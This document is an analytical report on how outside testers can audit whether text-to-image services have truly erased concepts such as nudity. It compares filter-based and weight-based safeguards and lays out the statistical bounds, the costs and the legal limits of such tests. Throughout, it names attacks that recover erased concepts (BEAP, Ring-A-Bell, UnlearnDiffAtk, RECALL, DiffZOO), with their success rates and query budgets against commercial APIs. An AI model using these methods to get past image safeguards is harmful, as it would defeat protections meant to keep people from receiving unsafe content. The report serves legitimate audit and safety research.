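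Art is especially difficult to classify. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), three classifiers flagged between 7.44% and 35.8% of the nudes from WikiArt as unsafe, and between 21.5% and 47.9% of a collection of censored contemporary art. The paper counts all of these flags as false positives because the pictures are artworks, but a tester looking for any kind of nudity would count many of them as correct.

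### When most detections are false

Suppose a service draws the concept in a share $\pi$ of its pictures, and the detector has sensitivity $r$ and false-positive rate $f$. The detector then flags a share

$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

of all pictures, and a share $r\pi/q$ of those detections is correct.

For NudeNet, $r = 0.5686$ and $f = 0.0024$. If one picture in 1,000 shows nudity, a test of 10,000 pictures contains 10 that do, and NudeNet finds about 6 of them. It also flags about 24 of the other 9,990. Four out of five detections are therefore false, even though its precision was 99.58% when half the pictures showed nudity. At these error rates, most detections are false whenever the concept appears in fewer than about one picture in 240.

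That threshold rises quickly with the false-positive rate. At 7.44%, the lowest rate for the WikiArt nudes, most of the positive results would be false even for a detector that missed nothing, unless the concept appeared in more than 6.9% of the pictures.

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

Kim, Min and Yang measured a rate of 14% for nudity on ESD. If NudeNet made the same errors on their pictures, the corrected rate would be about 24%. The same correction gives a slightly negative estimate for two detections in 1,000 pictures, so false positives alone could explain them.

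A search makes a false positive more likely because it gives the detector many chances to be wrong. Suppose a search checks up to 100 pictures from a model that never draws the concept, and stops at the first detection. If the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.24% and its errors are independent, the search has a 21% chance of a false success. That chance could be higher if the search uses the detector's score to choose its next prompt, because it may move towards pictures that trigger false detections.

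The best remedy is for a person to look at the flagged pictures, of which there are only about 30 in the example with 10,000 pictures. A second detector also helps if it makes different mistakes. OpenAI offers a free one, described in its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), that accepts text and images and returns a flag and a score for each category of harmful content. But it may be a poor choice for testing OpenAI's own image service. If the service's filter flags similar content, it will already have removed most of the pictures that the moderation model would flag.

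### Safeguards around deployed generators

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) is the most detailed recent account of a deployed generator's safeguards. OpenAI filters the training data with safety classifiers to "prevent or reduce" harmful content. A language model checks each customer request against the usage policy and may refuse it. A separate model then monitors the text and images that go into the generator, and can stop the request before the generator produces a picture. The same model also checks the finished picture before the customer sees it.

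In its system card, OpenAI doesn't describe any editing of the trained weights to remove a concept, though it may have done some, since a system card need not list every step of training. The safeguards it does describe that could keep a concept out of a picture are filters around the generator or choices about its training data. Its other measures, such as watermarks and account suspensions, don't affect what the generator can draw. OpenAI says the core safety stack has the same foundations as that of ChatGPT Images 2.0.

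Runway also describes safeguards outside the weights. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, it says it compares everything users upload with databases of known abuse material, runs a classifier to find new material, and uses further classifiers to detect attempts to create it. Two developers are too few to show what the whole industry does. Kim and Qi, who both list Amazon Bedrock Science as their affiliation, present concept erasure as a proactive alternative to external filtering. Their survey shows that researchers at a company that sells access to models take erasure seriously, but not that the company has deployed it.

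The distinction between filters and weights is less clear when one model handles both language and pictures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. Such a model could learn during training to refuse certain requests. The refusal would then come from the weights, even though the model might still be able to draw the concept.

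#### What OpenAI's own test measured

OpenAI tested the complete Images 2.5 system with prompts written to produce pictures that violate its policies. The table gives the results for the larger set and two of its categories when the system used the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst.

| Prompts | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
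| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |

The percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, of which 172 were blocked, 20 produced a safe picture and one produced an unsafe picture. On those counts, the service showed an unsafe picture for 0.52% of prompts, and 4.8% of the pictures it showed (1 of 21) were unsafe. The 0.52% figure measures the protection that the whole service gives. The 4.8% figure is a better guide to the generator itself, but it comes from only 21 pictures, and the filters had already removed the most suspicious requests.

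The 172 blocked prompts don't show how often the model would have produced sexual content without the filters. OpenAI puts every prompt that its moderation system blocked in the same column, whether or not the generator had already made an image.

### Telling the causes apart

When the API returns no picture of the concept, a tester has to consider at least five explanations. The table lists the evidence an outsider might find for each.

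| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What else could explain the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the prompt | An error that names the request stage | Very little, if the message is accurate |
| Rewritten prompt | A revised prompt without the concept | Very little, if the service returns the full revision |
| Filter on the picture | An error that names the output stage | A false positive by the filter |
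| Erased weights | A harmless picture from an unchanged prompt, when an earlier version drew the concept | New training data, or rewriting that the service doesn't report |
| Concept missing from the training data | A harmless picture from an unchanged prompt, and poor pictures of closely related things | Erasure that also damaged related concepts |

A tester can see signs of the first three causes if the service reports them, as OpenAI's partly does. No similar sign distinguishes erased weights from missing training data. A model that was never trained on nude pictures could respond to the same prompts in the same way as one that lost the concept completely. Missing data is unlikely to explain why a model can't produce a common object such as a church, because a large collection of captioned photographs would almost certainly include churches. It is a likely explanation when the missing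 concept is nudity, since developers deliberately filter such pictures out.

How much an outsider can learn from an API test depends on the concept tested. If a service draws everything except churches, the model itself was probably altered, because a filter is unlikely to block churches. Filters alone could explain a service that fails only on nudity.

If a filter blocks a finished picture, the generator may have drawn the concept it was supposed to have lost, so the block can be evidence against erasure. A tester can check this with control prompts that describe similar scenes without the concept. Suppose the filter blocks 60% of the finished pictures for prompts that ask for the concept and 2% for the controls. False positives are unlikely to explain a difference that large, so the generator probably still draws the concept. The comparison works only if the error message shows whether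 the filter blocked the finished picture or the request.

None of these checks is as good as a test with the filters off. A provider could run the same prompts directly on the generator and report how many pictures contain the concept, without giving anyone the weights.

### What 300 clean pictures show

Suppose a tester sends $n$ prompts, chosen at random and independently, and none of the pictures shows the concept. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

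$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 pictures shows the concept, the exact 95% upper bound on the rate at which the service produces it is 0.99%, and the approximation 3/300 gives 1%. At any higher rate, 300 pictures would all lack the concept less than 5% of the time.

OpenAI's 0.00% for extremism shows why the number of prompts matters. The percentages in that category are consistent with 39 prompts, and no unsafe pictures out of 39 gives an upper bound of 7.4% on the true rate. For sexual content, one unsafe picture out of 193 gives an upper bound of about 2.4%.

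Detector errors weaken the bound. If the detector finds only 56.86% of the nude pictures, then 300 pictures without a detection put the upper limit on the true rate at about 1.75%. A tester would need about 526 pictures without a detection to bring the limit back to 1%.

Repeating prompts can weaken the bound further. Sending 30 prompts ten times each produces 300 pictures, just as sending 300 different prompts once would. But if each prompt either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 9.5% rather than 1%.

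A refused request provides no information about the generator. If the service blocks half of the 300 requests and the other half produce clean pictures, the test still limits the rate for the whole service to 1%, but the limit for the generator rises to 2% because there are only 150 pictures to check. The 2% limit applies only to requests that pass the filters, and the blocked prompts may be the ones most likely to produce the concept.

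#### Random prompts and a determined search

The 3/n bound applies to the population of prompts that the tester sampled from. A sample of ordinary customers' requests can show how often a customer would see the concept by accident, but it gives almost no information about whether someone trying to find a prompt that works would succeed. If one prompt in a million always produces the concept, 300 random prompts have a 0.03% chance of including one, but a person who finds such a prompt can use it to produce the concept every time.

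In the golf-ball experiment by Komaei Koma and colleagues, the model erased with Receler produced no golf balls on 50 ordinary prompts, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on how often such prompts produce one. Yet BEAP's search succeeded on 92% of the same prompts. Both results can be correct because the search replaced the sampled prompts with others, which the bound does not cover.

The same statistics apply to searches if the tester treats each complete search as one trial. If 300 searches from randomly chosen starting prompts all fail, that search method probably succeeds less than 1% of the time with the same settings. A different method, or the same method with a larger budget, could still succeed. White-box testing has this limitation too, since an attack that follows gradients can miss a prompt that works.

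### Tests of commercial services

Researchers have tested commercial services for unsafe pictures in general more often than for a particular erased concept. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives results for two services on T2ISafety, a benchmark for text-to-image models. Google's Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52%, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 had 40%. Both did badly on violence and disturbing content.

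XSafeAI also reports that Nano Banana Pro seems to modify prompts to produce safer pictures, while Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or produces something highly toxic. Seedream's behaviour is some evidence that its protection comes mainly from filters, because the generator could evidently still draw the unsafe content when a request got through. The milder pictures from Nano Banana Pro are harder to interpret, because they could come from rewritten prompts or from a generator that had learned to avoid certain content.

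These safe rates are very different from OpenAI's, where only 1.09% of the test prompts led to an unsafe picture. OpenAI wrote its own prompts and used its own automated labels, so the gap isn't a fair measure of how much safer its service is. OpenAI warns in its card that the labels may contain errors and that the results apply to a fixed set of prompts.

Other tests aim to find individual failures. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes an investigation, reported by the BBC, in which researchers obtained graphic violence and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT's image generator using prompts that did not explicitly request either. This happened despite safeguards that OpenAI had added after disclosures in January 2026. The finding shows that the service could produce such pictures at the time of the test. It can't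 show how often ordinary customers would see them, because the researchers looked for prompts that worked.

#### A service can change between tests

A study that takes half a year to publish may describe a service that customers no longer use. OpenAI published the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026 and the one for version 2.5 less than five months later, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6.

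The filters can also change while the generator stays the same. In the card for version 2.5, OpenAI says it has continuously improved its safety classifier and policies. Even if a tester uses a dated snapshot of the generator, the filters around it may change, so a tester who gets a different result a month later can't assume the model changed. OpenAI also suspends some accounts when it detects repeated misuse in areas such as biological risk, so a long test might end early.

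Small differences between versions may be due to chance. For sexual content, four of the 193 prompts (2.07%) led to an unsafe picture in version 2.0, and one (0.52%) did in version 2.5. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which compares the prompts whose outcomes differ between the two versions, and found no significant change in the share of unsafe pictures shown in any category, although some of the shares of safe and blocked pictures did change significantly. To compare versions, testers should use the same prompts and run both versions on the same day, if the older one is still available.

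### Avoiding a concept and losing it

Even if a tester could rule out every filter, a clean result could mean either that the model avoids the concept or that it has lost it, a distinction Lu and colleagues make. In the first case, the erasure steers generation away from the concept but leaves the knowledge in place, so another input may recover it. In the second, the erasure makes the model unlikely to produce the concept by any route. Lu and colleagues expect the second kind of model to resist more attacks but lose more of its ability to draw related things.

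The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in the tests. For the last column, extra noise was added during generation, the process was repeated, and the picture closest to the concept was kept.

| Erasure method | Concept's prompt alone | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 30.7% |
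| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 11.0% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

A tester who sends ordinary prompts through an API can get only the results in the first column, where all seven methods score below 5%. Under textual inversion, their scores differ by more than 70 percentage points, but that test needs access to the model's internals. UCE and gradient ascent respond similarly to ordinary prompts, although with a learned embedding the UCE model still draws the concept most of the time and the gradient ascent model almost never does.

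Even the first column depends on a setting the provider controls. With the usual deterministic scheduler, the models rarely produced the concept when prompted with its name. With DDPM, a standard scheduler that adds fresh noise at each step, Lu and colleagues report rates of 16.85% for UCE, 20.38% for ESD-x and 13.00% for ESD-u. Part of the increase may come from choosing the best of several pictures, as they did when they added extra noise. If the scheduler does contribute to the increase, a provider could raise the rate without changing the weights or the filters.

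The pictures a model draws in place of an erased concept can be seen through an API, and they offer a clue to whether the model has lost the concept or avoids it. Lu and colleagues generated 25 pictures per concept at different strengths of erasure and compared them using CLIP. Models erased with gradient ascent or Task Vector often produced one consistent replacement, while ESD-x and ESD-u produced more varied pictures. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model that has lost a concept still follows the prompt and draws the nearest thing it can, whereas a model that avoids the concept receives little guidance towards anything in particular.

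Consistent replacements are a weak clue on their own. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce them, and so would a service that rewrites every mention of a church as "a building". Damage to related concepts is a second clue. If a service draws houses well but draws churches, chapels and cathedrals poorly, that pattern fits a model that has lost the concept better than one that avoids a word, though missing training data could also cause it.

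Access to the weights makes it much easier to show that a model has kept a concept, but testers still can't prove that the concept is gone. Lu and colleagues found cases in which textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk both failed to make models generate a church after the concept had been erased with gradient ascent or STEREO. Adding noise during generation, with the same prompt and seed, brought the church back.

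## What the tests cost

Someone with an erased model's weights can run thousands of attack steps for the price of renting a graphics card. An API customer pays for every picture, needs the provider's permission or at least its tolerance, and can lose the account before finishing the test. In both cases, people have to check at least some of the pictures.

### Computation and queries

The table compares seven methods of recovering nudity from a model after ESD has been used to erase the concept. P4D-N, UnlearnDiffAtk and RECALL run the model directly, so they make no API queries. The figures for these three come from Liu and colleagues, and those for Ring-A-Bell and REFORGE come from Zou and colleagues. The figures in the last two rows come from the papers that introduced those methods.

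| Method | Access needed | Queries per starting prompt | Average time per prompt | Hardware | ASR on ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D-N | Weights of the erased and original models | None | 238 s | Server with eight H100s | 62.68% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Weights | None | 232 s | Server with eight H100s | 51.41% |
| RECALL | Weights of a model that accepts images | None | 64 s | Server with eight H100s | 71.83% |
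| Ring-A-Bell | Text encoder | 1 | 320 s | One RTX 4090 | 78.66% |
| REFORGE | Text and image inputs | 1 | 35 s | One RTX 4090 | 65.33% |
| DiffZOO | Text input | Up to about 1,970 (estimated) | About 24 min (inferred) | — | 52% |
| BEAP | Text input | 32.1 on average over five models, at most 100 | — | — | 95% |

The times can't be compared across papers because the hardware differs. RECALL's 64 seconds were measured on a server with eight H100 data-centre processors, and REFORGE's 35 seconds on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. If a RECALL attack used all eight processors, it took 512 processor-seconds. REFORGE also needs less computation because it calculates gradients through an image encoder, not through the denoiser.

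Running times can differ widely even for the same method. Dang and colleagues list 24.2 hours for Ring-A-Bell on nudity and 40.3 hours for DiffZOO, but don't say whether these times are for one prompt or the whole set of 100. They probably cover the whole set. DiffZOO-Lite took 2.2 hours and generates at most 48 pictures per prompt, so if that time were for one prompt, each picture would have taken at least 165 seconds. If it covers 100 prompts, each picture took about 1.7 seconds, which is more plausible.

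On that reading, Ring-A-Bell took about 870 seconds per prompt, almost three times as long as Zou and colleagues measured. SneakyPrompt took less time than they measured, about 22 seconds compared with 290. Readers therefore cannot use either paper's times to predict how long a method will take on another machine.

A tester can run Ring-A-Bell's search once and send the resulting prompts to any number of services, but has to run UnlearnDiffAtk again for each erased model.

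### Counting BEAP's queries

The cost of a method that searches through the API depends mostly on the number of queries. For BEAP, Komaei Koma and colleagues reported an average of fifteen prompts per successful attack in the abstract of the May 2026 version of their paper. In the October version, they reported 32.1 queries per evaluated prompt, counting each failed search as a full 100 queries.

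Including failed searches in the second figure would explain very little of the difference. Both versions report how many rounds a successful search took on each of the five models, and the average is 3.07. Each round generates ten pictures, so a successful search took about 31 pictures. Fewer than 3% of the searches failed, so including them raises the average only to 32.1.

The abstract's figure of fifteen doesn't fit the May results. Even if the search had stopped at the first picture of its last round, it would have needed about 22 pictures. The five average round counts add up to 15.36, so the figure may be their sum, reported by mistake.

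BEAP's stopping rule has a much larger effect on the number of queries. The search continues until one picture passes all three scores, but the figure of 32.1 includes only the rounds until the concept appears. By the same calculation, passing all three scores takes about 87 queries per prompt, because only 53.2% of searches succeed and those that do take longer. A tester who only wants to know whether the concept can return could stop when it appears, which would cut the number of queries by almost two thirds.

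The May and October versions give the same averages, and also the same success rates and numbers of rounds for each of the five models. The rates for Ring-A-Bell and the unmodified prompts are identical too. The October results therefore aren't convincing as an independent check, and the 32.1 queries may really describe searches judged by NudeNet.

### An audit budget

Running BEAP on a commercial service from 200 starting prompts would require 6,420 pictures, at an average of 32.1 queries per prompt. If every search failed, it would require 20,000, or 100 per prompt.

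OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists image output from both gpt-image-2.6 models at $30 per million tokens. Text input costs $5 per million tokens, so at 50 tokens per prompt, the text for 6,420 requests would cost less than $2. Segmind, which resells access to the older gpt-image-2, also lists $30 per million output tokens in its *GPT Image 2 Pricing*. The cost of a picture depends on its size and quality. On 22 April 2026, Segmind measured the cost of a 1024 × 768 picture as $0.01 at low quality, $0.04 at medium and $0.15 at high.

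The table applies these prices to several tests. The random sample is large enough that, if no picture contains the concept, the 3/n rule puts the rate at which the service produces it below about 0.01%.

| Test | Pictures | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary prompts, one picture each | 200 | $2 | $8 | $30 |
| BEAP, stopping when the concept appears | 6,420 | $64 | $257 | $963 |
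| BEAP, stopping when all three scores pass | 17,400 | $174 | $696 | $2,610 |
| BEAP, every search fails | 20,000 | $200 | $800 | $3,000 |
| Random sample for a 0.01% bound | 30,000 | $300 | $1,200 | $4,500 |
| DiffZOO, every search fails | 393,600 | $3,936 | $15,744 | $59,040 |

The totals in the table are rough estimates. Segmind's prices are rounded to the nearest cent, so the low-quality totals could be off by as much as half, and the 2.6 models may use a different number of tokens per picture. OpenAI lists gpt-image-2 at $15 per million output tokens, half of Segmind's price, which would halve every total.

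The number of queries is the least certain part of the budget. The average of 32.1 queries comes from copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on which almost every search succeeded. The total increases with better erasure and would rise towards 20,000 on a well-erased commercial model, so a tester should budget for the maximum.

Generating images at low quality saves money but can change the result. A low-quality image may lack the detail that a detector needs, and customers who choose high quality may get images that the test never covered. Testers can search at low quality and repeat the successful prompts at high quality, but this misses prompts that produce the concept only at high quality.

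Sending the ordinary prompts first also makes sense. In the tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, unmodified prompts produced nudity in an average of 27.2% of pictures across the five erased models. If a service did the same, $8 at medium quality would be enough to show that the concept was still there, and the tester could save the searches for prompts that failed to produce it.

Besides generating pictures, BEAP asks a language model for ten new prompts in each round, which comes to about 642 requests for 200 searches at the average rate. The tester's computer also has to score each picture with three small models. The choice of language model seems to matter little, since Komaei Koma and colleagues saw no significant difference when they replaced DeepSeek-V3.1 with a Qwen 2.5 model.

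#### The same audit with the weights

UnlearnDiffAtk takes 232 seconds per prompt, so 200 prompts would take 12.9 hours. RECALL takes 64 seconds per prompt and would need 3.6 hours. If each H100 rents for $3 per hour, UnlearnDiffAtk would cost about $39 on one H100 or $309 on all eight, and RECALL would cost between $11 and $85.

Failed attacks would raise these totals, because RECALL's average excludes them. A larger model would raise the totals further. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk took more than 20 minutes per prompt on FLUX, so 200 prompts would take at least 67 hours. At the same price, that would still cost only about $200 on one processor.

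The white-box audit costs about as much as the black-box one, and often less. Estimating gradients through the API costs far more. UnlearnDiffAtk uses 40 gradients for a single prompt, and estimating them would take 4.7 million pictures, which would cost $47,000 even at one cent each.

### Checking the pictures

Paying people to judge the pictures can cost more than generating them at medium quality. If a person needs ten seconds per picture, checking 30,000 takes 83 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that comes to about $1,670.

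A detector reduces the labelling work, but the same number of pictures then gives a weaker bound. NudeNet finds only 56.86% of nude pictures, so the tester would need about 52,800 pictures without a confirmed detection to establish the same 0.01% bound. The extra 22,800 would cost $910 at medium quality and $3,420 at high quality. Paying one person to check each picture would cost more than the extra pictures at medium quality, but less at high quality.

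Buying more pictures helps only if the detector's misses are spread fairly evenly across different kinds of pictures. If NudeNet always misses nudity in a certain artistic style, extra pictures in that style won't reveal it. A tester should therefore also have someone check a random sample of the pictures the detector passed.

Checking the flagged pictures takes little time. NudeNet has a false-positive rate of 0.24%, so it would flag about 127 of 52,800 pictures even if the service never showed nudity. One person could check those in 21 minutes. Because annotators often disagree about unsafe images, two people should judge each picture independently, which brings the total to 42 minutes of work.

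Measuring the detector's sensitivity is harder. To estimate a sensitivity near 57% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 377 pictures known to contain the concept. A service that almost never draws the concept can't supply them. The tester can generate them with another model, but then has to assume that the detector works equally well on both models' pictures.

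### Rate limits, terms and the law

Rate limits can make a test take too long even if the tester can afford it. If a provider allows five pictures a minute, the 6,420 pictures for BEAP would take about 21 hours, the random sample of 30,000 just over four days, and the full DiffZOO audit almost 55 days. A tester can run many searches at once, but each round of a BEAP search can't begin until the previous one has been scored.

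Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the time spent on queries is a limitation of their method. Partly because of this, they replaced the live services with open-source versions.

Refusals also increase the number of requests. In OpenAI's own test, its service blocked 89.1% of the prompts for sexual content. At that rate, a tester would have to send about 275,000 such prompts to see 30,000 pictures, and a provider could reasonably regard that as abuse.

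A provider's terms may forbid getting around its safeguards, and searching for prompts that restore an erased concept could break such a rule even if the concept is harmless, such as a church. Opening more accounts to avoid a rate limit could also break the terms. Researchers should read the terms before they start and ask for written permission if the wording is unclear. If they ask, however, the provider will know who is testing and could treat that account differently from others.

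Suspension can also distort the result. If a provider closes the account because the tester repeatedly requested or produced nudity, the completed searches are no longer a random sample of those planned, since the ones most likely to attract attention may be missing. Testers should report how many searches they planned and how many they completed, and shouldn't count the missing ones as failures to recover the concept.

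Some tests may be illegal to run, because sexual images of children can be illegal to make even when no real child is involved. United States federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, and British law makes it an offence to make an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A researcher who tried to produce such a picture to test a model might be committing the offence the safeguard is meant to prevent. Good intentions aren't automatically a defence, and the provider's consent can't make the picture lawful.

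In November 2025, the British government proposed changing the law so that approved AI developers and child-protection organisations could test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. Without that permission, an outside tester has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the developer removed the relevant material from the training data. That evidence comes from the developer's records, which testers can't access through the API.

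### Arranged access

A developer that arranges the test can remove several of these obstacles by raising the rate limit, exempting the account from suspension, turning off the filters or running an attack on the weights. This would take very little extra computation compared with training the model.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the general case for such arrangements in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that a system has far too many possible inputs for an auditor to understand it from queries alone, so the conclusions depend on which inputs the auditor chooses. Black-box access also prevents the auditor from studying the filters separately from the rest of the system. A developer who knows the test can change the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying problem.

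In experiments by Lu and colleagues, UCE and gradient ascent seemed to erase concepts about equally well when tested with ordinary prompts. Only the deeper tests showed how much more of the erased concept UCE had kept. A developer who expected to be tested with ordinary prompts could pass by weakening the link between the concept's name and the picture.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box tests, because their results show how the system would behave in practice and don't depend on the model's design, and because they carry less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues object to stopping at that minimum, which is compatible with this argument. Even an auditor who has the model's weights needs black-box tests to find out what customers can obtain.

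#### Forms of access

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to run the white-box tests and publish the results. No outsider sees the weights, and the audit of 200 prompts might take less than a day. But the developer then chooses the attack, the number of iterations and the detector, all of which strongly affect the success rate. An outside auditor could reduce the developer's influence on the result by fixing the settings in advance, keeping the starting prompts secret until the test begins and checking the pictures afterwards.

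In a second arrangement, the auditor works under supervision on the developer's premises or computers. Casper and colleagues propose secure research environments for this, along with legal mechanisms that other audited industries already use. The auditor can change the attack when the first attempt fails, which matters because different attacks find different weaknesses. This arrangement takes more of the developer's staff time, and the auditor still has to trust that the model on those computers is the one customers use. Comparing that model's pictures with pictures from the API, using the same prompts and settings, would give some reassurance.

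The third arrangement is an interface that lets the auditor run any computation on the model without copying its weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access and say it otherwise permits the same techniques as full white-box access, including gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of internal activations.

An interface to a text-to-image model could return the gradient of a chosen loss with respect to the text embedding. UnlearnDiffAtk could then run its 40 updates with about 40 requests instead of generating 4.7 million pictures. Each request would also take far less computation than generating a picture.

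Gradients reveal some information about the weights. For a model the size of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an audit with 200 prompts would return 8,000 gradients of 59,136 numbers each, or about 473 million numbers. The denoiser has about 860 million weights. The gradients contain overlapping information, and recovering weights from them would be very difficult, so an auditor couldn't necessarily reconstruct half the model. But the risk gives a developer a reason to cap the number of requests. A safer design would run the whole search on the developer's computers and give the auditor only the finished prompts and pictures.

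More limited help would still be useful. If the interface returned the filter's score, a search could try to improve that score after a blocked request. Access to the model before erasure would let the auditor check that the test prompts worked on it and run P4D in its strongest form.

Some of the most useful evidence is outside the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests. Training records could show whether a model that can't draw nudity had the concept erased or was never trained on it. The developer can provide those records without exposing the model's weights.

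#### Objections from developers

Developers have reasons to refuse testers access to a model's weights. Weights are valuable and easy to copy once they leak, and a list of successful attack prompts could help people misuse the live service. Supervised access and a confidential reporting period reduce these risks but do not eliminate them.

Another objection is that deeper access is unnecessary. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than "direct access to source code", such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is more plausible for source code than for weights, since one can learn almost nothing about whether a denoiser can draw a church by reading the program that runs it. The claim also concerns performance, which ordinary inputs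 can measure fairly well, but tests of erased models suggest that access to the weights is better for finding out whether a hidden ability remains.

Casper and colleagues report that, as of January 2024, the publicly known external audits of leading systems had relied on black-box access and limited documentation such as model cards. Developers carried out most evaluations of proprietary systems themselves and chose what to disclose. OpenAI did the same with its September 2026 results for ChatGPT Images 2.5. Rerunning its 193 sexual-content prompts with the filters off would cost about $8 at Segmind's medium-quality price.
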